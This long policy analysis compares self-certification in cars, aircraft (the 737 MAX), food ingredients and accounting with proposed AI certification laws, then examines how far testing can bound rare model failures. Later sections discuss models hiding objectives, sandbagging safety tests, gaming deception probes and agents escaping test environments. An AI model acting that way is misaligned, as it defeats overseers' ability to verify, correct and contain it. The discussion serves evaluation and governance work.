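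In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government does not approve a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer fixes a label to each car certifying that it conforms to all applicable federal safety standards. The U.S. Code prohibits the manufacturer from issuing the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

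The word "knowing" alone would let a carmaker protect itself by not testing the brakes. This clause prevents that, because a reasonable carmaker would have tested them. A carmaker that took proper care and still missed a fault has not issued a wrongful certificate. The law does not specify which tests to run, so the company can rely on crash tests, computer simulations or engineering analysis, provided the choice was reasonable.

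The stated purpose of the federal vehicle safety law is to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, deaths and injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, decides which risks are unreasonable and writes standards to limit them. Carmakers certify only that their cars meet these standards, not that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. One standard requires a passenger car with its brakes working normally to stop from 100 kilometers an hour within 70 meters.

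The law also requires each standard to be objective, which a court enforced in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). NHTSA wanted carmakers to protect passengers in crashes without relying on them to buckle their seat belts, and planned to measure the forces on a test dummy. Nobody doubted that crashes kill people, but the carmakers complained that the agency had described the dummy too loosely. Two dummies could both fit the description and give different readings in identical crashes, so a company might pass its own test and fail the government's. The court agreed and sent the standard back for the agency to specify the dummy properly.

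That ruling resembles Ng's objection to SB 1047, but the problem it identified had a remedy, because the dummy's designers could specify its neck and chest more exactly. Researchers could likewise write a more exact specification for a test of whether a model answers dangerous questions, but they have not yet agreed on an equivalent of the dummy for loss of control.

NHTSA buys cars from dealers and tests them. If one fails, the manufacturer has to recall the model and fix it for free. Reasonable care can protect the company that signed the certification from a fine, which is roughly $28,000 per violation and can exceed $100 million for a related series of violations, but not from the recall. SB 53's good-faith exception, by contrast, excuses an honest mistake about catastrophic risk without requiring the developer to change the model.

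A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous. General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths. Some GM employees had known about problems with the switch for about a decade before the 2014 recall. The label certifying that each car met the standards was little help in finding the fault. Regulators pursued the fault as a safety defect, which carmakers must report and repair whether or not it breaks a standard.

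### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers face a far more demanding number. A failure that would probably destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. The figure comes from rough arithmetic. Older airliners had suffered a serious accident about once in every million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. The regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the total:

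(1 in 1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

No company can confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The result depends on the engineers' assumptions that failures are independent and that pilots will respond in a particular way when something breaks.

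An aircraft manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how the aircraft meets each requirement and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA then makes its own finding before certifying the design. In practice, the FAA delegates much of the checking to manufacturer employees authorized to act on its behalf. By late 2016, Boeing's authorized staff were handling 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

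The MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. That rating let Boeing avoid the strictest analysis, and MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and counteract it within about four seconds.

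In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The crews could not regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019), a report by the American agency that assisted in the investigations, examined Boeing's faulty reasoning. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator, but had not simulated the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Both crews had to work out what was wrong amid several conflicting warnings.

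Boeing had evidence against the assumption years earlier. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. It later increased the maximum tail movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and many of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

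The FAA formally found that the MAX complied, through a process with a written standard, a numerical target and thousands of documents. When regulators grounded the aircraft, it had made roughly half a million flights. Even if each had lasted three hours, the crash rate would have been about one in 750,000 flight hours, more than a thousand times what the target allows for a single cause. A safety assessment with correct arithmetic can still give a useless answer if one assumption about human behavior is wrong.

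The legal results resemble those of the Scrushy case. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. The charge concerned what two of its pilots had told the officials who set training requirements, not the engineering assessment. A jury acquitted one of those pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. Congress had more effect on future certificates with a December 2020 law that required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and their assumptions about pilots.

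An officer certifying an AI model would rely on similar assumptions, for example that users cannot remove the safeguards or that staff will notice when an agent misbehaves. The FAA could learn from a century of crashes which assumptions tend to fail, but the officer would have no comparable record.

### Food ingredients and the agreement of experts

In the United States, companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they use a new food additive, but the law exempts any substance that is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. Calling a substance GRAS is a claim about expert opinion, because the definition reproduced in Open Casebook's *GRAS* requires the recognition to come from experts qualified by training and experience to evaluate safety.

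The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines "safe" as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the intended use will do no harm. This definition does not require proof that a substance is harmless. According to LegalFix's *Eligibility for classification as generally recognized as safe (GRAS)*, the regulation also requires "common knowledge" of the substance's safety throughout the community of scientists who know the subject.

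Serious disagreement among experts, which makes an AI certificate hard to check, defeats a claim that a food ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS). In 2010 the FDA warned four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks that it knew of no basis for considering their use of caffeine GRAS, given the concerns scientists had raised. In 2015 it concluded that qualified experts no longer agreed on the safety of partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat. The FDA did not have to prove the substance unsafe in either case. If an ingredient loses GRAS status, a company can still ask the agency to approve it as an additive, so the disagreement moves the decision from the company to the regulator.

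An inspector could in principle verify a GRAS claim by reading the published studies and asking the experts, but the company decides for itself whether the experts agree. HHS, the US health department, confirms that manufacturers have been free to reach their own GRAS conclusions since 1958 and have never had to tell the FDA. Outsiders may not know that a substance is in the food supply, or which experts the company asked, even though a GRAS conclusion is supposed to rest on common knowledge.

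Companies that want the FDA's view on an ingredient can send it a voluntary notice. The Federal Register's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016) made this system permanent. The eCFR's *Part 1 of a GRAS notice* requires a responsible official, attorney or agent to sign the notice and certify that, to the best of the company's knowledge, it is "complete, representative, and balanced", with unfavorable information included. This certificate is well drafted because an investigator who finds an unfavorable study in the company's files that the notice left out can show that the statement was false without deciding whether the ingredient is safe.

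But the experts who made the safety determinations in these notices were rarely independent. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012, so it did not cover companies that kept their determinations to themselves. Employees of the manufacturer made 22 percent of the determinations, and employees of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made 13 percent. Expert panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made the rest.

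Whether anyone discovers a mistake depends on how fast the ingredient does harm. In 2022, nearly 400 people reported illness after eating a lentil dish from the company Daily Harvest, which recalled it within about two months of launch. Investigators later suspected tara flour, an uncommon ingredient, and in 2024 the FDA announced that it was not generally recognized as safe (GRAS). But partially hydrogenated oils stayed in food for most of a century. Government scientists estimated that removing the remaining oils could prevent up to 7,000 deaths a year, but nobody could trace an individual heart attack to them.

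GRAS conclusions also go out of date. The FDA tells companies in its guidance to consider them in light of what is known at a given time, since the science can change, but the voluntary system gives a company little reason to revisit a favorable conclusion.

FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), a proposal from August 2026, would make GRAS notices mandatory. The FDA would publish the notices and its responses, and would have up to 360 days to examine each notice. DLA Piper's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification program and expanded oversight of food ingredients* (2026) explains that a company would satisfy the requirement once the FDA accepted its notice as complete, whatever the agency later thought of the science. The company could sell the ingredient before and during the review. Failing to send a notice would not make the ingredient unlawful, but the FDA would consider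 that when choosing what to investigate.

For ingredients already on sale, companies could send a shorter filing within a year of the rule taking effect. DLA Piper advises clients to finish any pending determinations before then so that they qualify for the shorter filing. The proposal may therefore lead companies to rush their self-certifications before any scrutiny begins.

The proposal is far from becoming law. Keller & Heckman's *FDA Announces Proposed Mandatory GRAS Notification Rule* (2026) puts the compliance date 18 months after the rule takes effect, and reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said Congress may need to give the FDA more authority. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a serious legal challenge. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, welcomed the proposal but complained that it lacked clear enforcement and would still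 leave the FDA without complete information about chemicals already in food.

The group had hoped that New York would go further and require companies to disclose ingredients they had judged to be GRAS, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November (Post-Journal, 2026, *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill*). In December the FDA extended the comment deadline for its own proposal because food manufacturers wanted more time, according to Beach (2026, *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule*).

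### The five schemes side by side

| | Accounts | Cybersecurity | Cars | Aircraft | Food ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the signer certifies** | The report is fair and complies with the rules | Material compliance last year, or an admission of failure | The car meets federal safety standards | The design meets the requirements | The notice is complete and balanced (if the company sends one) |
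| **Signer** | Chief executive and finance chief | Top executive and security chief | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; the FAA makes its own finding | Company official, attorney or agent |
| **Standard** | Accounting and reporting rules | Part 500 | Objective performance tests | Detailed rules and a one-in-a-billion target | Agreement among qualified experts |
| **Evidence** | Audited books, evaluation of controls | Supporting documents, kept five years | Whatever reasonable care requires | Tests, analyses and stated assumptions | Published science and expert opinion |
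| **Penalty** | Up to 20 years in prison | Civil fines | Civil fines; recall regardless of fault | Loss of certificate, fines, prosecution for fraud | FDA action against the ingredient; prosecution for lying to the agency |
| **Record** | Few convictions, many civil cases | Settlements after break-ins | Routine tests and recalls | Two crashes after a finding of compliance | Many claims that no regulator sees |

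### Standards, records and visible failures

The severity of the penalty does not explain which certificates people can check. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, officers can face 20 years in prison, yet a jury did not convict Scrushy even after five insiders testified against him. The New York department cannot threaten prison, but it wins settlements using screenshots of a login page. Three other factors explain why some certificates can be checked and others cannot.

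Sworn compliance statements depend partly on a written standard that two inspectors would apply in the same way. Car safety is the best example, because the law requires such a standard and a court enforced that requirement in *Chrysler*. Who writes the standard also matters, because a carmaker that set its own required stopping distance could always pass.

The inspectors also need records that the signer does not control. Food is the worst case, since a company can reach its conclusion in private, with experts it chose. Boeing had plenty of records, but the officials who were relying on pilots to react quickly never learned of the test pilot's slow reaction in 2012.

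Finally, failures have to show up soon enough for the signer's mistakes to be corrected. A car that brakes badly fails a test on a track, and a company with weak passwords may be hacked within a year. Plane crashes are conspicuous and investigators are good at explaining them, so the wrong assumption about MCAS came to light within two years of the MAX entering service, but only after 346 deaths. The harm from trans fat took decades to come to light, and it killed more people.

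By this measure, the AI laws do best where they require statements about conduct. Under SB 1047, an inspector could have checked an officer's statements about the tests and the safety protocol much as New York checks a cybersecurity certificate. But each company would have written its own protocol, and a weak one would have been easier to follow. SB 53 has the same weakness because companies write their own safety frameworks.

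The declaration that a model carries no unreasonable risk was hard to verify. No agency had written down which risks were acceptable, the tests recorded only part of what the declaration covered, and a catastrophe might come years later or never. Congress's FRONTIER Act also combines claims that others can check with a judgment they can't. Others could check an assessor's report against test logs and the assessor's independence against bank records, but there is no measurable standard, such as a stopping distance, for judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk.

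How easily a false certification can be exposed also depends on the harm. If an officer certifies that AI agents cannot reach the internet from a company's test environment, an escape can disprove it within days, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. A model's help with a biological weapon might go undetected until an attack, and perhaps even after one, because investigators would have to find out which model the attacker had used. The harm from emotional dependence on chatbots looks more like the harm from trans fat, because it is spread thinly over millions of people who have many other reasons to be lonely.

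### Whether certificates change conduct without prosecutions

Counting convictions may miss most of the effect of certificates. A finance chief who has to sign for a whole company can ask the head of each division to sign for its own figures first, and many companies adopted this practice after 2002. Dozens of people then have to decide whether to sign before the report reaches the chief executive. On this view, Sarbanes-Oxley works because it influences people's behavior, even though hardly anyone goes to prison.

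In August 2002, HealthSouth's finance chief, Weston Smith, balked at signing the certification of the company's financial reports, but gave in. The following March he went to federal prosecutors, and the company's accounting fraud, which had run since the 1990s, was exposed within weeks. Having to sign apparently made him face a personal risk he had been ignoring. But he was also under pressure because the SEC was already investigating sales of HealthSouth stock by the company's founder, Richard Scrushy.

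Evidence from larger samples points the same way, but it also suggests that some of the dishonesty moved to decisions the certificate did not cover. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies became more cautious in the accounting judgments that raise reported profits. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, also found less manipulation of the accounts after 2002. But companies more often tried to reach profit targets by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An officer can truthfully certify accounts that record such decisions, even when the decisions are foolish.

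Neither study can isolate the effect of the signature. The same law created a new regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on internal controls, and one of the largest accounting firms had just collapsed over its work for Enron. Any of these could have frightened finance staff.

Experiments can isolate the effect of an oath, but only for small stakes. In *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they earned money and reported it for tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths made people more honest, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved cheating. The other 11 made no clear difference. A much-cited earlier paper reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead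 of the bottom, but the effect failed to replicate, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

So certificates probably change conduct by a moderate amount that depends on the wording. Even a moderate effect is useful when a false statement could hide a dangerous model, and looking only at Scrushy's acquittal understates it. But the players in the tax game knew what they had earned, and Smith knew that HealthSouth's figures were false, whereas the companies that picked their own panels of food experts may have been sincere.

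The same limit applies to internal certificates. A division head can certify what the division sold because they know it. Likewise, the person in charge of biological testing at an AI company could sign that every result is in the file, and might then hesitate to leave one out. Asking that person to sign that the remaining risk is reasonable would only shift the guess from the officer to a subordinate.

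## How far testing can bound a risk

Suppose a company tests a new model 10,000 times without a failure, and the head of testing truthfully signs that the file contains every result. The certifying officer still has to infer the model's risk from those results. If the tests resemble real use, a simple formula gives the highest failure rate consistent with the results.

### What a run of clean tests rules out

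Call the chance that the model fails on any one use p. If the tests are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which

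(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can rule out a death rate above 3 percent, but not a rate of 2 percent.

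For an AI model with a billion uses a day, the formula gives these results:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate left | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | About 1 in 930 | About 1.1 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The first row is based on a real study that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite it in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* and comment that "zero is not a rate". The true rate may be far below the ceiling, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

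Requiring more confidence raises the upper limit on the error rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tested models on school mathematics problems, gives a limit of 5.3 in a million for models that made no mistakes in a million attempts. Someone or something also has to judge every answer. At one minute each, a person would need about 5,700 years without a break to judge three billion answers.

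### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into this problem long before AI models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered software that has to meet the aircraft industry's one-in-a-billion target. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion of a program, who watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

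t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

An observer who already had good reasons to trust the program could claim more, but very little of that confidence would come from the test. A developer's track record doesn't add much confidence either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe products in a row, the ninth would have a 9 in 10 chance of being safe. This argument would be weaker for an AI company's models, because a new model can often do things that the earlier ones couldn't.

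Fixing the faults that testing reveals brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures. A company that retrains a model to remove a bad behavior has a similar reason to restart its count of tests without failures.

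Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to do this. If the cars did sometimes kill people, estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for that fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

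AI companies can run a model millions of times a day, so running enough tests is less of a problem for them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. They had never claimed that testing stops working at a particular failure rate. But they pointed out that as tests get longer, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that judges the results can recognize a failure.

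### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Researchers are also looking for ways to measure rare failures without billions of tests. Safety training changes the probabilities with which a model chooses each next word. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse that change and exaggerate the reversal until failures become common, count the failures, and extrapolate back to the original model. With about 1,000 judged outputs and a preliminary scan that takes little compute, they could estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, though one was about an eighth of that rate and another was five times that rate.

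This is an improvement, but the team tested it only on short pieces of code from one small model. Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to save effort, which is to monitor the model's internal signals as it writes and devote more of the testing to answers that seem to be heading toward a failure.

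Another approach is to forecast how bad the worst prompts will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on a sample of 900. For misuse, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a company about a problem before release, but too rough to show that a model meets a strict limit.

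*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that the chance of a harmful answer to a particular prompt is at least a certain amount. An inspector could use such a proof to refute an officer's claim that the chance is lower. The proof is little help to an officer who wants to show that a model is safe, because the true chance could be much higher than the proven minimum.

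### Why AI tests break the assumptions

The 3/n formula assumes that the tests are independent and a fair sample of real use. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 100 questions. If rewording a question never changes whether the model fails, the company has in effect run 100 tests, and the ceiling rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100.

Sometimes, though, a prompt's wording makes a large difference. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which trivial changes to a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. A model that passes tests with the company's wording may therefore fail with a user's. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another, and a company about to release a model doesn't yet know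 what people will ask it.

People who want to misuse a model choose their prompts deliberately. Suppose the failure rate after 10,000 clean tests is at the ceiling. Someone who then makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so will usually need fewer attempts, and can share a prompt that works. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that deliberate attacks can make catastrophic failures much more common. A failure rate measured on ordinary prompts may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from attacks, even if it estimates the risk of accidents fairly well.

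The model can also change after the tests. If a company gives it web access, memory or the ability to run code, the old results apply to a less capable system. Even without new tools, a short test may miss what happens over weeks of use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes Google DeepMind's tests for covering only single sessions, because a model might come to understand its situation gradually over many sessions.

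Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. A better prompt or some extra training might reveal an ability that 10,000 clumsy prompts missed. The early draft of SB 1047 covered this possibility. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

### What counts as a failure

All of this arithmetic requires a definition of failure. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that claims of dependability be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For a mathematics problem, a failure is a wrong answer. Reichherzer and colleagues could use a program to detect one kind of insecure code. The method of Nazeri and colleagues needs an "oracle" to label each answer harmful or harmless, and their proofs are only as meaningful as those labels.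 The oracle could be a list of banned words, another AI model or a human moderator.

Errors by the judge change the bound. If a judge misses half of all failures, n tests with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above about 6/n. When experts disagree about what counts as a failure, as the clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies to distressed users sometimes did, nobody can say how many failures the judge is missing.

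Catastrophes are even harder to count, because testers can't let one happen. They have to count something else, such as answers that specialists consider usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Three such answers in 10,000 don't mean three attacks in 10,000 uses, because most people who see them won't want to attack anyone. But one determined person might need only one answer. To estimate the risk of deaths from the rate of bad answers, the officer also has to estimate who the users are, how much the answers help them and what else might stop them. Experts disagree about those estimates, and construct validity is a problem here, as it was for the written biology tests. More tests would measure the rate of bad answers more precisely but wouldn't solve either problem.

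### A proposal to certify failure rates

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposed scheme, before anyone certifies a system, a public authority sets the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. Engineers can't work out the right rate from data. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will tolerate in exchange for faster travel.

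In the second stage, the developer tests the system against that number. The method suits systems that sort inputs into categories, such as a car's camera that has to detect pedestrians:

1. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare or noise.
2. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer.
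3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rescales them if they don't.
4. From the curve, the tester calculates how often a wrong answer would win.
5. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's number. Testers use the curve to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear among the copies, which is meant to avoid the 3/n limit. But the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where few results are available to check it.

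A certificate under this scheme would cover random disturbances within the chosen range, but not deliberate attacks or inputs outside that range. This coverage makes sense for scratches on a camera lens, but SB 1047 was mostly about people misusing a model and models acting on their own.

The method is also less reliable for language models. When testers add typing errors to a prompt, the scores often are not normally distributed, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one comparison the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures. That error is small for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion, the target Levy and Perl use in their example of an emergency braking system. They calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula they acknowledge is conservative. Under this formula, shrinking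 the margin to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence would take more than two quintillion images. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and did not certify a real one.

The first stage is more useful for AI certificates than the second. If a regulator published a failure rate and a test, an officer could certify that the model passed, much as a carmaker certifies that a car meets the braking standard, and an inspector could repeat the test. The regulator would be responsible for deciding how much risk is reasonable. But Levy and Perl say no major jurisdiction has set such a failure rate. For loss of control, a regulator would also struggle to list the relevant inputs or to say which behavior counts as a failure.

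### Whether tests can rule out a hidden property

A tester can count a failure only if it shows up in the test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioral tests therefore can't verify an important class of claims. Suppose a company says its model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it. Behavioral tests record only what the model does. A model that concealed such a goal during testing would leave the same record as a model without one, so an inspector couldn't tell from the record which of the two the company had built.

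More clean tests do not make a hidden objective less likely if a model that had one would conceal it perfectly. An inspector who put the chance at 10 percent beforehand should still put it at 10 percent after a million clean tests. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, found a practical version of this problem. The tests were meant to show that the model lacked the awareness it would need to deceive its testers. But a model with that awareness could deliberately do badly on them, so the results were reliable only if the model did lack it.

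Two other papers reach similar conclusions mathematically. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the limit comes from relying on behavior alone, so more thorough tests wouldn't remove it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that tests can miss a danger even if the model isn't deceptive, because it might behave dangerously only in a situation that rarely comes up in tests. If that situation arises in one test prompt in a million, a company that runs 100,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it.

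The argument against relying on tests is strongest when concealment is perfect. If a model with a hidden objective showed signs of it in one of every 1,000 tests on average, 3,000 tests would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one sign, and an inspector who recognized it would learn a good deal. Nobody knows how often a real model would show such signs, so an officer can't safely assume that the rate is zero or that it is one in 1,000.

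Seth and Sankarapu also examined 21 laws, standards and other governance documents. For each, they compared the model access needed to check the relevant safety claims with the access outside evaluators usually get. They marked a document green if evaluators could routinely do the checking, amber if they could do part of it under special arrangements, and red if it required access they don't generally have. They rated 16 documents amber and three red, including SB 1047 and SB 53. They rated Singapore's AI Verify testing program part green and part amber, and did not rate a United Nations resolution.

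These ratings are weaker evidence than the logical argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, and they acknowledge that the ratings involve judgment. They rated SB 53 red because they read it as assuming that developers can show a model has no dangerous properties. But most of the law's duties concern conduct, which an inspector can check from records. Seth and Sankarapu accept that lawmakers may have chosen to regulate the process because nobody could verify the outcome. Their argument applies better to the SB 1047 declaration that a model posed no unreasonable risk.

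They also concede that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias or a model's performance on specified inputs. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, since one clear success is enough. AI Verify did best in their ratings because it mostly requires these narrower claims.

One reply is that aviation and medicine also rely on limited tests, and people still fly and take medicines. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers and doctors know more about how their products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the possible failures. This is fair, although the 737 MAX showed that engineers can miss a failure even with that knowledge.

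A more promising reply is that a company may not need to know a model's goals if it can limit what the model can do. For instance, it could require human approval for risky actions or cut off the model's internet access. An inspector can check whether those restrictions are in place, but they sometimes fail, as they did when agents got out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments in 2026.

### Evidence from inside a model

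Examining the two models' internal workings might distinguish them when testing their behavior can't. A linear probe is a simple program that learns to recognize a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies a deceptive answer. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In another experiment, teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, and those with tools for studying its internals did better than a team with less access.

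The probe results are less reassuring when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, then among a million answers the probes would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Investigators would have to look through roughly 100 false alarms for every real case. A result with no flags is also ambiguous, because the probe was trained on known examples and might miss a form of deception they didn't include.

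Models also store many ideas in overlapping internal patterns, so a pattern that seems to represent deception may represent something else as well. A company under pressure to pass could train its model to produce the internal pattern that inspectors look for. Outside evaluators rarely get access to a model's internals. Behavioral tests are quicker and cheaper than inspecting internals, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the research on internals, still considers them essential for screening models and deciding what to investigate further.

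Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which inspectors would look for agreement among three kinds of internal evidence. A probe would have to predict when the model will refuse a dangerous request. Researchers would disable the parts of the model that seem responsible and see whether it stops refusing. They would also compare the model before and after safety training to check that the training produced the pattern. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and inspectors would publish the result whether or not the model passed.

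Parts of this are feasible now for models with up to about 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but not yet for the largest models. Even a successful trial would support only a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses requests for help with a biological weapon under stated conditions. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that governments ask developers for narrower claims if inspectors can't reproduce the internal evidence.

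## What a structured safety argument adds

Evidence that a model refuses certain requests, or that it passed 10,000 tests, is not enough to support a conclusion about the whole model. Engineers in dangerous industries use a safety case to connect such evidence to a conclusion about the whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Developers start writing one at the beginning of a project and revise it until the system goes out of service.

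Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published structured safety arguments about their models. Carmakers have more experience with such arguments, and "unreasonable risk" is already a technical term in their industry.

### "Absence of unreasonable risk" in automated cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic systems in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the definitions behind this phrase. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under society's moral standards.

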